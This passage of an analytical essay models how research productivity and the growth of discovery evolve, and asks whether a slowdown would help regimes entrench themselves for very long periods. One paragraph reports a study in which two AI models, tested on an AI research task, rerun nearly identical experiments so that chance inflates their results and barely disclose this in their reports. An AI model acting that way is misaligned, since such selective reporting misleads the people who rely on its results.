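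Google and Anthropic could both be right about themselves. One might expect METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers if one company had sped up a lot and others had not. Industry-wide figures can mislead because they may accelerate even when no company does. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

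All of this concerns AI that helps people, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI can do a whole research project by itself. Owen and Bye chose a training method in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for the models being tested to have seen it. Owen and Bye gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a method that would beat an existing one.

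After an adjustment for how slowly its method ran, Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make their results look better, and gave little or no sign of this in their reports. If a person has to check every result, AI saves less time.

Newer models whose training data probably described the method still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea seems to be hard for them, as well as coming up with one. But the test compares AI with a single human invention, and companies have released stronger models since. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The models' failure to match the method fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the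 most important parts of training.

### Drugs, materials and the narrowing of topics

In laboratory science, the best evidence covers scientists' careers and choice of topics more than their discoveries. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6% with the adoption of AI, and their engagement with each other's work fell by 22%.

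The career figures are correlations. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories are probably quicker to adopt new tools, and they would have published more than their colleagues anyway. The narrowing is harder to explain this way. AI needs data, so it draws researchers to questions that already have plenty of it. The 4.6% contraction is small, but it is a move toward more crowding and would lower the crowding exponent λ if it continued. Most of the papers also predate AI systems that can plan and run research themselves, which might have different effects.

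Drug research offers some encouraging individual cases. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 71-patient trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had identified the protein to attack and helped to design the molecule. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger and longer trial is needed to establish whether the drug works.

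Drug research has become more productive only if approvals per effective researcher have risen, and a single success would not show that, even if it were certain. Trials take years, so most drugs that chemists began to design with the AI of 2025 or 2026 will not reach the regulator until the 2030s.

A 2024 study of AI in materials science, once praised by prominent economists, is worthless as evidence. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product designs. These results seemed to show AI's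 effect at every stage from discoveries to products, and they were convincing partly because they were so close to what many readers expected.

The genuine results in materials are again mostly about volume. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including 380,000 that were the most likely to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a selection and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A list of candidates can still save chemists time, but technology advances only when somebody makes the materials and finds a use for them.

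### Has the decline reversed anywhere?

No field has clearly shown a rise in research productivity. AI research comes closest when measured by growth, since Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than before, but the effort behind them has probably grown even faster. When the measure is results, mathematics comes closest. Each mathematician now gets more results, though how many depends on the backlog, and a full calculation would have to include the cost of computing.

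In ordinary software and scientific publishing, total output has increased a lot, but output that people use has increased much less, if at all. Nobody has reliably measured AI's effect on the rate of improvement in drugs or materials, and for drugs it is still too early to do so. It is also too early to look for an effect in total factor productivity, because one or two good years could not show that AI had changed the trend.

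For a regime that hopes discovery will slow down, total growth matters more than growth per researcher. At Anthropic, progress appears to have doubled while each unit of work yielded less. Rulers who watched only research productivity would have expected progress to slow.

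## Once research effort stops growing, does discovery slow down or end?

Research effort at Anthropic has probably grown fast enough to speed up progress even though each unit of work yields less. No research effort can grow like that forever, because people, energy and matter are limited. In the standard model, once effort levels off, discovery keeps slowing but never stops. It ends only if effort keeps shrinking or inventions run out.

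### Why research effort has to level off

Much of the past growth in research effort came from changes that can happen only once. American incomes have grown by 2% a year in recent decades, and Charles Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people in research and a better match between people and jobs. Americans born in the 1880s spent around seven years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have stayed at about that level. Years of schooling and the share of workers in research both have upper limits. When these sources of growth run out, only the 0.3 points remain, and only while the population keeps growing by about 1% a year.

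Better training can't indefinitely make up for a lack of growth in the number of researchers. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of schooling then multiplies a researcher's output by about 2.7. Later generations with the same schooling get the same multiple, so output per researcher rises once and then stays level.

AI researchers don't have to be born or educated, but they do need computers and energy. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, warns that physical limits may soon end economic expansion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) describes one of Murphy's calculations, in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. Meeting that demand would require covering all the Earth's land with solar panels in less than 350 years and capturing the Sun's entire output within 1,350.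 After 2,500 years it would require the energy of every star in the galaxy, although light takes far longer than 2,500 years to cross the galaxy. Nuclear fusion would not help much, since any source on Earth that met the demand after 1,400 years would have to give off more energy than the Sun.

More efficient software would let the same energy support more AI researchers, but a program can't become infinitely efficient. Settling space would help for longer, but settlers who spread out in all directions at a constant speed control a volume that grows only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years that volume would be growing by about 0.3% a year, and after 10,000 years by about 0.03%. Research effort could therefore keep growing for a very long time, but its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

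### What a constant research force would discover

Suppose research effort has stopped growing altogether. In the idea production function, only the level of technology can then change the growth rate:

growth of A = g₀ · (A/A₀)^(−β)

A₀ is the level of technology at the start, g₀ is its growth rate at the start, and β is the difficulty exponent. One can solve the equation by looking at the quantity (A/A₀)^β. Its percentage growth is β times that of A, which makes it β·g₀ divided by the quantity itself. The quantity therefore rises by the same absolute amount, β·g₀, every year. It starts at 1, so after t years

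(A/A₀)^β = 1 + β·g₀·t

If β is 3, roughly the estimate for the US economy, and technology starts at a level of 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, the cube of technology rises by 0.03 a year. Technology doubles when its cube reaches 8, which takes 7/0.03, or about 233 years. It doubles again when the cube reaches 64, 2,100 years from the start. Each doubling multiplies the cube by eight, so it takes roughly eight times as long from the start to reach each doubling as it took to reach the one before. The third comes after about 17,000 years, the fourth after 137,000 and the fifth after 1.1 million.

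Growth in year t is g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t), which soon comes close to 1/(β·t). Because the starting rate g₀ drops out, an economy that starts out growing fast ends up growing at almost the same rate as one that starts slowly, about 0.03% a year after a thousand years.

Suppose AI suddenly multiplies effective effort, S^λ, by 1,000. This takes a thousand times as many researchers if the crowding exponent λ is 1, and a million times as many if λ is 0.5. The cube of technology now rises by 30 a year instead of 0.03. Technology reaches each level a thousand times sooner, so it doubles for the first time after about 12 weeks and for the fifth time after roughly a thousand years.

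If AI increases research effort a thousandfold, technology doubles about 8.3 times in a million years, compared with 5 times without AI. The extra 3.3 doublings make technology ten times as advanced, ten being the cube root of 1,000. Most of the gain comes early. After the first thousand years, growth with AI has also fallen to about 0.03% a year, and from then on the two economies grow at practically the same rate.

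The burst could even lengthen the wait for further progress afterwards. If AI raised research effort a thousandfold for a century and effort then returned to its old level, technology would double nearly four times during the burst, but the next doubling would take about 700,000 years. This is because the AI researchers would already have made the discoveries that would otherwise have taken people a hundred thousand years.

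The table compares these results with three variants. Growth starts at 1% a year in every case except the one with AI, where the extra research effort raises it immediately.

| Case | First doubling of technology | Doublings in 1,000 years | Doublings in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, β = 3 | 233 years | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Effective effort 1,000 times as large, β = 3 | 12 weeks | 5.0 | 8.3 |
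| Constant effort, β = 1 | 100 years | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Effort shrinking by 1% a year, β = 3 | never | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Constant effort, β = 3, inventions run out at four times today's technology | 233 years | 1.7 | 2.0 |

When β is 1, technology rises by 1% of its starting level every year. This looks like Philippon's additive growth, except that research effort stays constant instead of rising steeply. Even in this more favourable case, the growth rate is below 0.1% a year after a thousand years.

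If inventions run out, discovery stops rather than slowing forever. With a limit at four times today's level of technology, a constant research force would reach it in 2,100 years, while one with a thousand times the effective effort would take about two years. In practice, the last few inventions would probably be hard to find, so progress would slow before it stopped.

Five doublings in a million years would make technology 32 times as advanced. American TFP has roughly tripled since the 1930s, or about 1.6 doublings, and the same decades brought nuclear weapons, computers and the internet. By this crude standard, a constant research force would produce about three times as much change in a million years as Americans have seen since the 1930s. With AI, that much change would fit into the first thousand years.

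### A shrinking research force

A research force could also shrink. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children each in the late 2010s, while a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. The average was also 1.7 in China, and it was 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The world average was still 2.5, but it had been falling for decades. Most forecasters had assumed that the world's population would level off at eight to ten billion, and Jones asks what would happen to growth if it fell instead.

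If research effort shrinks by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. With λ at 1, the level of technology depends only on the total effort so far, so the formula for constant effort gives the limit when the time is set to 100 years. The cube of technology rises from 1 towards 4, which means technology levels off 59% above today's level. Half of that rise comes in the first 50 years. If effort shrinks by 0.5% a year, the total is 200 years of work, and technology levels off 91% above today's level.

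Jones similarly finds that incomes would end up 60% to 90% above today's if the population fell by 1% a year. Even if discovery never got harder, incomes would rise by only about 170% in total. Living standards would level off while the population slowly disappeared, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

Here discovery ends because nobody is left to look for new inventions, although plenty remain to be found. In Jones's model, even a small population continues to make discoveries and get richer without limit if it keeps its size, but more and more slowly. If the research force fell to an eighth of its present size and stayed there, discovery would take eight times as long (with λ at 1).

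A very small population might also lose knowledge, which the formula does not allow for. Jones cites Michael Kremer's observation that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, and that the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, but a nearly empty planet might lose technology as Tasmania did.

The population seems unlikely to shrink at a steady rate until nobody is left. Groups that have many children make up a growing share of each generation. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have recently averaged more than seven children. AI also weakens the link between births and research, because a factory can replace a worn-out computer whatever the birth rate. Research effort would then shrink only if the owners of the machines let it, or if energy or materials ran short.

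### Stretching a century of data

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. The estimate of β for the US economy rests on about 80 years of data, and a million years is more than 12,000 times as long. Perhaps more importantly, technology doubled less than twice in those 80 years. Using the estimate for the fifth or eighth doubling assumes that discovery will keep getting harder at the same rate in fields that do not exist yet.

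The results also depend heavily on β. With constant research effort, technology would double about five times in a million years if β is 3, seven times if it is 2, and 55 times if it is 0.2, the figure for computer chips. Fifty-five doublings would multiply technology by more than 10¹⁶, and nobody can say what TFP would mean in such an economy.

The chip example also shows why β can't stay constant for ever. Suppose the number of chip researchers stayed constant, β stayed at 0.2, and the transistor count initially grew 35% a year from the roughly 200 billion on a leading chip today. After about 2,250 years, a chip would have as many transistors as there are atoms in a gram of silicon. Long before then, designers would have to improve something other than the transistor, or accept that discovery had become much harder.

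Progress may also be uneven. *Technological progress* (2021), a blog essay, compares the set of known technologies to a territory expanding across rough ground. Inventors sometimes meet cliffs, such as the difficulty of flying economically faster than sound, and occasionally reach a fertile valley such as computing, where one advance makes many others easy. If the terrain has no overall trend, long lulls will alternate with bursts of invention, and the pace will depend less on research effort than on how hard the next inventions are. The formula would then describe the average pace at best, and a burst might come after 50,000 years of little progress.

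### Atoms and economic growth

Several writers argue that growth must end because the universe is too small for it. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth can't continue as it is, and will either stagnate, accelerate sharply until it reaches its limits, or collapse in some catastrophe.

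People can create value without using more matter, as they do when they write a better song, so limited matter might not limit growth. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky imagines a perfect year, in which each second is worth as much to one person as the world's entire annual output is today. If every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying such a year, 2% annual growth would reach their total value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky accepts that this does not prove such growth impossible, but sees no good reason to expect it from a trend only a couple of centuries old.

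In *Limits to growth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued that current growth rates could not last another ten thousand years, even if people could use all the matter within a million light years. He thought virtual reality, however enjoyable, was unlikely to raise living standards by enough orders of magnitude to sustain that growth. In a later book, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson extends the claim to useful innovation, arguing that both it and growth must end soon on a cosmological timescale, "unless we greatly misunderstand the nature of physical law".

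Faster growth reaches any limit sooner, so Hanson's pessimism is consistent with his suggestion that the economy might soon double every few days, although a 2009 post on Econlib finds the combination strange. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that if output doubled every two weeks or so, the economy would grow as much in less than a century as it would in 10,000 years at today's pace.

The calculations are convincing evidence that steady percentage growth cannot last, but they have little bearing on whether discovery ends. In the constant-effort model, percentage growth almost vanishes long before the number of atoms becomes a limit. With β at 3, technology would need about 10²¹³ years to improve by Karnofsky's factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰. A civilisation could stay within every limit that Karnofsky and Hanson describe and still make occasional discoveries for as long as it lasted.

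Hanson's claim about innovation therefore needs the further premise that people will eventually know everything useful about how to arrange matter, and counting atoms doesn't establish that.

### Could inventions run out?

MacAskill's argument in Forethought that technological change will slow down and finally end rests on a similar premise. But only the claim that change will end completely requires a limited space of inventions. In the constant-effort model, the supply of inventions is infinite and growth still fades, because each improvement is harder to make than the last.

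In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of discovery would affect when they obtained each capability, but not which ones they ended up with.

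Bostrom's conjecture is easier to believe because it is about capabilities rather than inventions. Engineers could go on designing different aircraft forever, but once people can fly anywhere on Earth cheaply and safely, another design adds little to what they can do. The number of important basic capabilities might therefore be limited even if the number of designs is not. However, nobody has a list of these capabilities, and people in 1800 would hardly have thought to include writing software or editing genes.

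Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people might never develop it although they could. A long series of hard but manageable steps would only delay a capability. To put it out of reach would take a different kind of difficulty, such as that of an enormously complex machine that fails if any part is wrong and that nobody can build or test piece by piece.

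Bostrom's conjecture deliberately sets timescales aside, but they matter for what is discovered in any given period. With β at 3, a constant research force would need a billion years to reach the level that AI researchers with a thousandfold advantage reach in a million. A capability beyond that level will probably never be obtained on Earth, because the ageing Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. The conjecture also assumes that research continues. If effort shrank by 1% a year, all future research would amount to only a century's work at the initial rate, and many possible capabilities would probably remain undiscovered.

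The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can go on creating knowledge without end, because every solution raises new problems. He also argues that people can bring about anything the laws of nature allow once they know how. The first claim is plausible, especially in mathematics, where there are infinitely many theorems to prove. But endless discovery doesn't have to keep expanding what people can do, since mathematicians could prove theorems for a million years without affecting what anyone can build.

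The number of possible combinations seems to support Deutsch. In Charles Jones's recipe model, 233 ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms in the galaxy, so no research force could try them all. The number of different machines of a given size may still be finite, and Bostrom remarks that a closed system with finitely many states must eventually stop changing or repeat itself. But the number would be so large that this limit has no practical importance.

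Even if discovery never ends, its effect depends on whether the best designs keep improving. A good bicycle chain already passes on about 98% of the rider's power. Engineers could invent new chains forever, and none could improve on that figure by much more than 2%. Many other measures of performance have similar ceilings, including the efficiency of engines and solar cells. Once existing technologies neared their ceilings, overall progress would depend on finding new things worth doing. No one has shown whether the supply of those is limited.

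### Limits in physics and mathematics

The laws of physics set some ceilings. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits of memory. The ordinary computers he used for comparison performed 10¹⁰ operations a second, about forty orders of magnitude fewer. If performance kept doubling every two years, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation, even one that spread through space at the speed of light. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which reports both results, expects practical and economic obstacles to end the trend much earlier.

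These limits leave enormous room for improvement. They also apply to hardware, but a computer that can't get any faster can still run new programs. Showing that programs will stop improving too requires a proof that no better method exists. Such proofs are rare, but computer scientists found an important one in November 2026.

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its component frequencies. Phones, medical scanners and radio receivers compute it constantly. For six decades, the standard method for a signal with n samples took a number of steps proportional to n log n. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs very slightly fewer, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026) that OpenAI then proved on 24 November that about n·√(log n) operations are enough, and that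 no method can use fewer in the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only simple steps such as adding two numbers or multiplying one by a constant.

For a signal with a million samples, n log n is about 20 million and n·√(log n) about 4.5 million. These formulas leave out constant factors, which could make the new method slower in practice. Engineers can still reduce those factors, build faster chips or find ways to avoid the transform. But in this model nobody will ever find a method whose number of steps grows more slowly as signals get longer, so that line of improvement has ended, no matter how many researchers work on it.

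An unproved limit is much less secure, as researchers had found out a month earlier. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Each condition involves three variables, which can each be true or false. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try, and every extra variable doubles the number. Researchers had found methods much faster than trying every combination, but the time they took still rose by a fixed percentage with each added variable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could avoid this.

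On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation, found by its AI, of the exponential time hypothesis. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic published its own method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of it without human input. The time these methods need still grows quickly, so large problems may remain out of reach in practice. The refutation also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, which would mean that 3-SAT can be solved in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

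The hypothesis had seemed safe mainly because many able people had failed to find a better method in about 25 years. Researchers had also used it to argue that many other problems were hard, which discouraged work on them. Now that the hypothesis has turned out to be false, those arguments have lost their support, so it is worth looking again for faster ways to solve those problems.

The speed-of-light limit and Lloyd's limits on computing are better supported than the Exponential Time Hypothesis was, because they follow from theories that physicists have tested in many other ways. They are still less certain than the result on the Fourier transform, since an experiment could in principle overturn those theories. No proof or tested theory supports the general claim that useful inventions will run out. The main evidence for it is that discovery has become harder, but this would be just as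 likely if the supply were endless and the easy inventions came first.

Waiting might not settle whether discovery slows down or ends. In the example with constant effort, technology grows by only 0.003% a year after 10,000 years, a rate no statistician could distinguish from zero. People living then might conclude that nothing was left to invent. They might be right, or they might be about to be proved wrong, like computer scientists in September 2026, a few weeks before the refutation.

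## Would slower discovery make a regime last longer?

Rulers who want their regime to last need the inventions that could bring them down to become too rare or too weak to matter. They do not have to know whether discovery will end.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe two ways technology has changed societies' values. Some inventions favour people who hold certain values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept inequality. Other inventions, such as the printing press, change which ideas spread easily. Both kinds of change would stop at technological maturity.

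They argue that a regime might not have to wait that long. An invention that favours one set of values decides who wins only if the competing groups start out fairly equal. They find it implausible that any technology would let a powerless faction overtake a coalition that already dominates and can build as many loyal AI systems as it likes. Such a coalition could also stop invention altogether if it feared that unfamiliar situations might change its AI systems' goals.

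MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that technological change, and the disruption it causes, would slow even if technological maturity were far off, because less and less would be left to explore.

None of these writers estimates how much longer a slowdown would allow a regime to last, but a simple model gives a rough idea.

### A survival model

Suppose each doubling of technology has a 10% chance of ending the regime. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. The chance of surviving n doublings is then

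survival = 0.9ⁿ

If research effort stays constant and the difficulty exponent β is 3, technology doubles about 5 times in a million years, and the regime has a 59% chance of lasting that long. If AI makes effective effort a thousand times as large, technology doubles about 8.3 times and the chance falls to 42%. If technology instead grew by a steady 2% a year, it would double about 28,900 times, and the regime would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

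The regime has a 50% chance of surviving about 6.6 doublings. At 2% growth, that many doublings take about 230 years. With constant effort, they take 29,000 years if AI does the research and 29 million years if it does not.

The assumed 10% risk per doubling is hard to check against history. American total factor productivity has doubled about 1.6 times since the 1930s, so the assumption implies that new technology alone would have ended about one regime in six over that period. That doesn't seem absurd, but the wars and revolutions of those decades had many causes, and no one can say how many regimes would have fallen without new technology. The next table therefore shows how the chance of lasting a million years changes with the assumed risk. The column with 55 doublings uses the β of 0.2 for computer chips.

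| Assumed risk per doubling | 5 doublings | 8.3 doublings | 55 doublings | 28,900 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 95% | practically none |
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 58% | practically none |
| 10% | 59% | 42% | 0.3% | practically none |
| 30% | 17% | 5% | practically none | practically none |

A regime could not survive a million years of steady growth even if its risk were only one in a thousand per doubling. But such growth is impossible, so comparisons with the last column exaggerate the need for the brake. The realistic cases are in the other columns, where the result depends at least as much on the risk per doubling as on how strongly discovery slows.

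### The danger comes early

The totals for a million years hide when the danger occurs. The following table uses the 10% assumption again.

| Years since the start | Chance that the regime still exists, without AI | Chance that the regime still exists, with a thousandfold research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 10 | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 93% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 53% |
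| 100,000 | 67% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 59% | 42% |

With AI, the regime faces as much danger in its first year as it would in a thousand years without AI. Almost half of the 8.3 doublings happen within the first century, and 60% within the first millennium. Discovery slows afterwards, but by then the regime has either fallen or survived its most dangerous period.

A regime that survives its first thousand years has about a 70% chance of reaching a million years, whether or not it used AI. After the first thousand years, it has about an 11% chance of ending each time its age increases tenfold. Declining research productivity slows discovery equally well with or without AI, but it takes effect too late to help with the early burst of discovery.

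The model probably understates the danger of the burst, because it assigns the same risk to a doubling that takes 12 weeks as to one that takes 233 years. A government with 12 weeks to respond to a new weapon has little time to build a defence or change its laws. If each doubling in the first century carried a 30% risk and later ones 10%, the regime's chance of lasting a million years with AI would drop from 42% to 16%.

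MacAskill expects a burst of this kind. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He expects it to bring dangers such as easily available biological weapons and highly persuasive new ideologies, which could upset the balance of power.

He also thinks the same dangers would give rulers a strong reason to tighten their grip. Widespread surveillance would help them catch people making biological weapons and also help them stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that a period of enormous change could allow regimes to entrench themselves and last for an extremely long time. Human rulers might have to try to entrench themselves even if they cared only about their own lifetimes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that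 if AI speeds up wars and shifts of power as much as it speeds up thought, people could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year.

Rulers could secure their power for a million years in stages. MacAskill imagines a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such stages would cover more than a million years. If each stage carried a 10% risk, the government would have only a 17% chance of completing them all. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, its chance would be 81%. The strategy therefore works only if each stage lets the government make the next one considerably safer as well as longer.

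### Rare inventions add up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) prove a similar point about human extinction in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They call the chance of catastrophe at each moment the hazard rate. Humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over all future time, is finite. If the hazard rate falls too slowly, the cumulative risk is still infinite.

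In the survival model, the rate of discovery falls too slowly to stop the number of doublings from growing without limit, so the regime's chance of survival approaches zero. But it declines so gradually that, without AI, the regime would still have a 42% chance of existing after a billion years.

If inventions do run out, the chance of survival stops falling. With a limit at four times today's technology, the regime would face only two more doublings, and its chance of surviving them would be 81% however long it lasted afterwards. The speed of research would not change that final figure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute the same result to a model by Charles Jones, in which each risky technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and pulling it sooner does not make it more dangerous.

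Slower discovery reduces this kind of risk only if it delays some inventions past the period in which rulers want to be safe. A delay of a thousand years may be very useful to a government that plans for a century, but it is almost useless to one that plans for a million years.

### Productivity and political upheaval

Doublings of productivity are a poor measure of political danger. Thomas Philippon's figures show British incomes starting to grow only in the second half of the seventeenth century, well after the Reformation. If growth elsewhere in Europe was similarly slow, the survival model would show hardly any technological change while Luther's pamphlets were dividing the Church. Nuclear weapons also transformed relations between states in 1945 without making the average worker noticeably more productive. Other advances, such as better soybeans, raise productivity but threaten few governments.

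The brake also appears when technology is measured by counting inventions instead of by productivity. In Samuel Kortum's model, in which researchers draw techniques at random, every tenfold increase in the total research done so far yields about 2.3 improvements to each product. With constant effort, each tenfold increase takes longer than the last, so improvements become rarer in much the same way as doublings of productivity do.

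The size of the danger depends on the number of lines of research. If researchers work on 10,000 products and one improvement in a thousand is dangerous, each tenfold increase in research brings 23 dangerous improvements. If each has a 10% chance of bringing down a regime, the regime has only a 9% chance of surviving all 23. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a strong brake on each line of research can still leave a great deal of danger if there are many lines.

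Kortum's calculation also covers only products that researchers are already working on. In a new field, early attempts often succeed, so even after a long lull a regime could face a cluster of inventions that no one could have predicted from productivity trends. That danger would end only if there were nothing left to invent or if the regime could withstand surprises.

### Old inventions in new hands

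A technology can also cause upheaval long after its invention. The Church's difficulty in 1517 came from the spread of the printing press, which was by then more than 60 years old. A brake on invention would not have prevented this. Even if European inventors had stopped work in 1455, printers could still have carried Gutenberg's press across the continent.

The same could happen with weapons. Suppose only a few governments can build a certain weapon because it needs rare equipment and hundreds of specialists. As manufacturers sell the equipment more widely and the knowledge leaks out, smaller groups become able to build it, even if nobody improves the design. AI could speed this up by doing the specialists' work for every group.

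Existing technologies can spread only until everyone who wants them has them, and their costs cannot keep falling forever without new discoveries. If invention slowed sharply, the spread of existing technologies would probably prolong the danger by decades or centuries rather than by a million years. But a regime that keeps a dangerous technology secret has to prevent leaks for as long as the regime lasts.

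Slower discovery also shrinks a leader's advantage over its rivals. Suppose two states each use AI to increase their research effort a thousandfold, but one starts a year earlier. When the second begins, the first has technology about 3.1 times as advanced. By the tenth year the lead has shrunk to about 4%, and by the hundredth to 0.3%, even if the second state copies nothing. The second state is still a year behind, but by then a year of research adds very little.

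A leader who wants lasting dominance would have to turn a technological lead quickly into something more durable, such as a much larger stock of machines or the disarmament of rivals. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks the opportunity could be large, because if AI caused an explosion of progress, being a few months ahead could amount to a lead of several centuries at the old pace. If the leader failed to use that lead, the slowdown would help everyone else catch up.

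Slower discovery helps a regime that is already behind. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that as long as free states exist, totalitarian ones must either let future leaders learn from the outside world, which may undermine those leaders' loyalty, or fall dangerously behind. If the outside world hardly advances, a regime can isolate its future leaders with much less risk of falling further behind.

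A country that isolates itself can become vulnerable if others keep inventing, as Japan did. While fairly isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, according to a historical account that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm with guns. Japan's problem was partly that it had given up a technology that was already centuries old, but foreign ships and weapons had also improved a great deal in the meantime. If they had not improved, the fleet would have been less alarming.

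Slower discovery would also tend to preserve the existing balance between attack and defence. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone developed new ways to attack. If invention slowed while defence was easier, several states could each keep their territory for a very long time, but if it slowed while attack was easier, the inventions that might have protected them would be delayed.

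### Threats that return every year

Some threats depend on how much time passes rather than on how much people discover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its civilisation for good. At that rate, about one in a million per year, a regime that faced no other danger would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years.

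They expect a regime run by AI to do much better than that, because it could keep copies of everything in many places and use energy sources that work without sunlight. But the same arithmetic applies to any recurring threat, whether an asteroid, a software fault or a conspiracy. Adding a one-in-a-million annual risk to the technological risk in the model would reduce the chance of lasting a million years from 59% to 22% without AI, and from 42% to 15% with it. To have a 90% chance, a regime would need to keep its total risk below an average of about one in 9.5 million a year.

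After about 50,000 years, new technology would pose less danger to the regime each year than a constant one-in-a-million annual threat, so slowing discovery further would hardly help. If the regime is to last a million years, the constant threat would be the larger danger for most of that time.

Slower discovery can even make such threats worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish between risks from developing a technology and risks from living with it. A world that stopped inventing today would keep its nuclear weapons, and if they carried any constant yearly risk of catastrophe, one would eventually be certain. They argue that returning to the technology of 1924 would not help much either, because people would probably face the dangers of the past century again. The later version of their paper (2025) concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth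 that minimises risk is typically above zero.

Suppose existing weapons have a 0.1% chance each year of ending the regime, and a complete defence against them will arrive after two more doublings of technology. With constant research effort and no AI, the regime waits about 2,100 years for the defence and has a 12% chance of surviving that long. With a thousandfold research effort, it waits about two years and almost certainly survives the weapons. The doublings add the same risk in both cases. If each has a 10% chance of ending the regime, the chance of surviving both is 81%, so faster discovery is still far safer in this example.

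Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote about extinction, but regimes can fall in many ways that leave most people alive. A vaccine that protects the population against a plague also protects people who want to overthrow the government. Richer societies may also spend more on safety, as the two economists expect, but citizens and rulers may want protection from different things. Their result is good evidence that stopping research does not guarantee security, but it doesn't show that faster research would make a government last longer.

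### Would a dominant institution need the brake?

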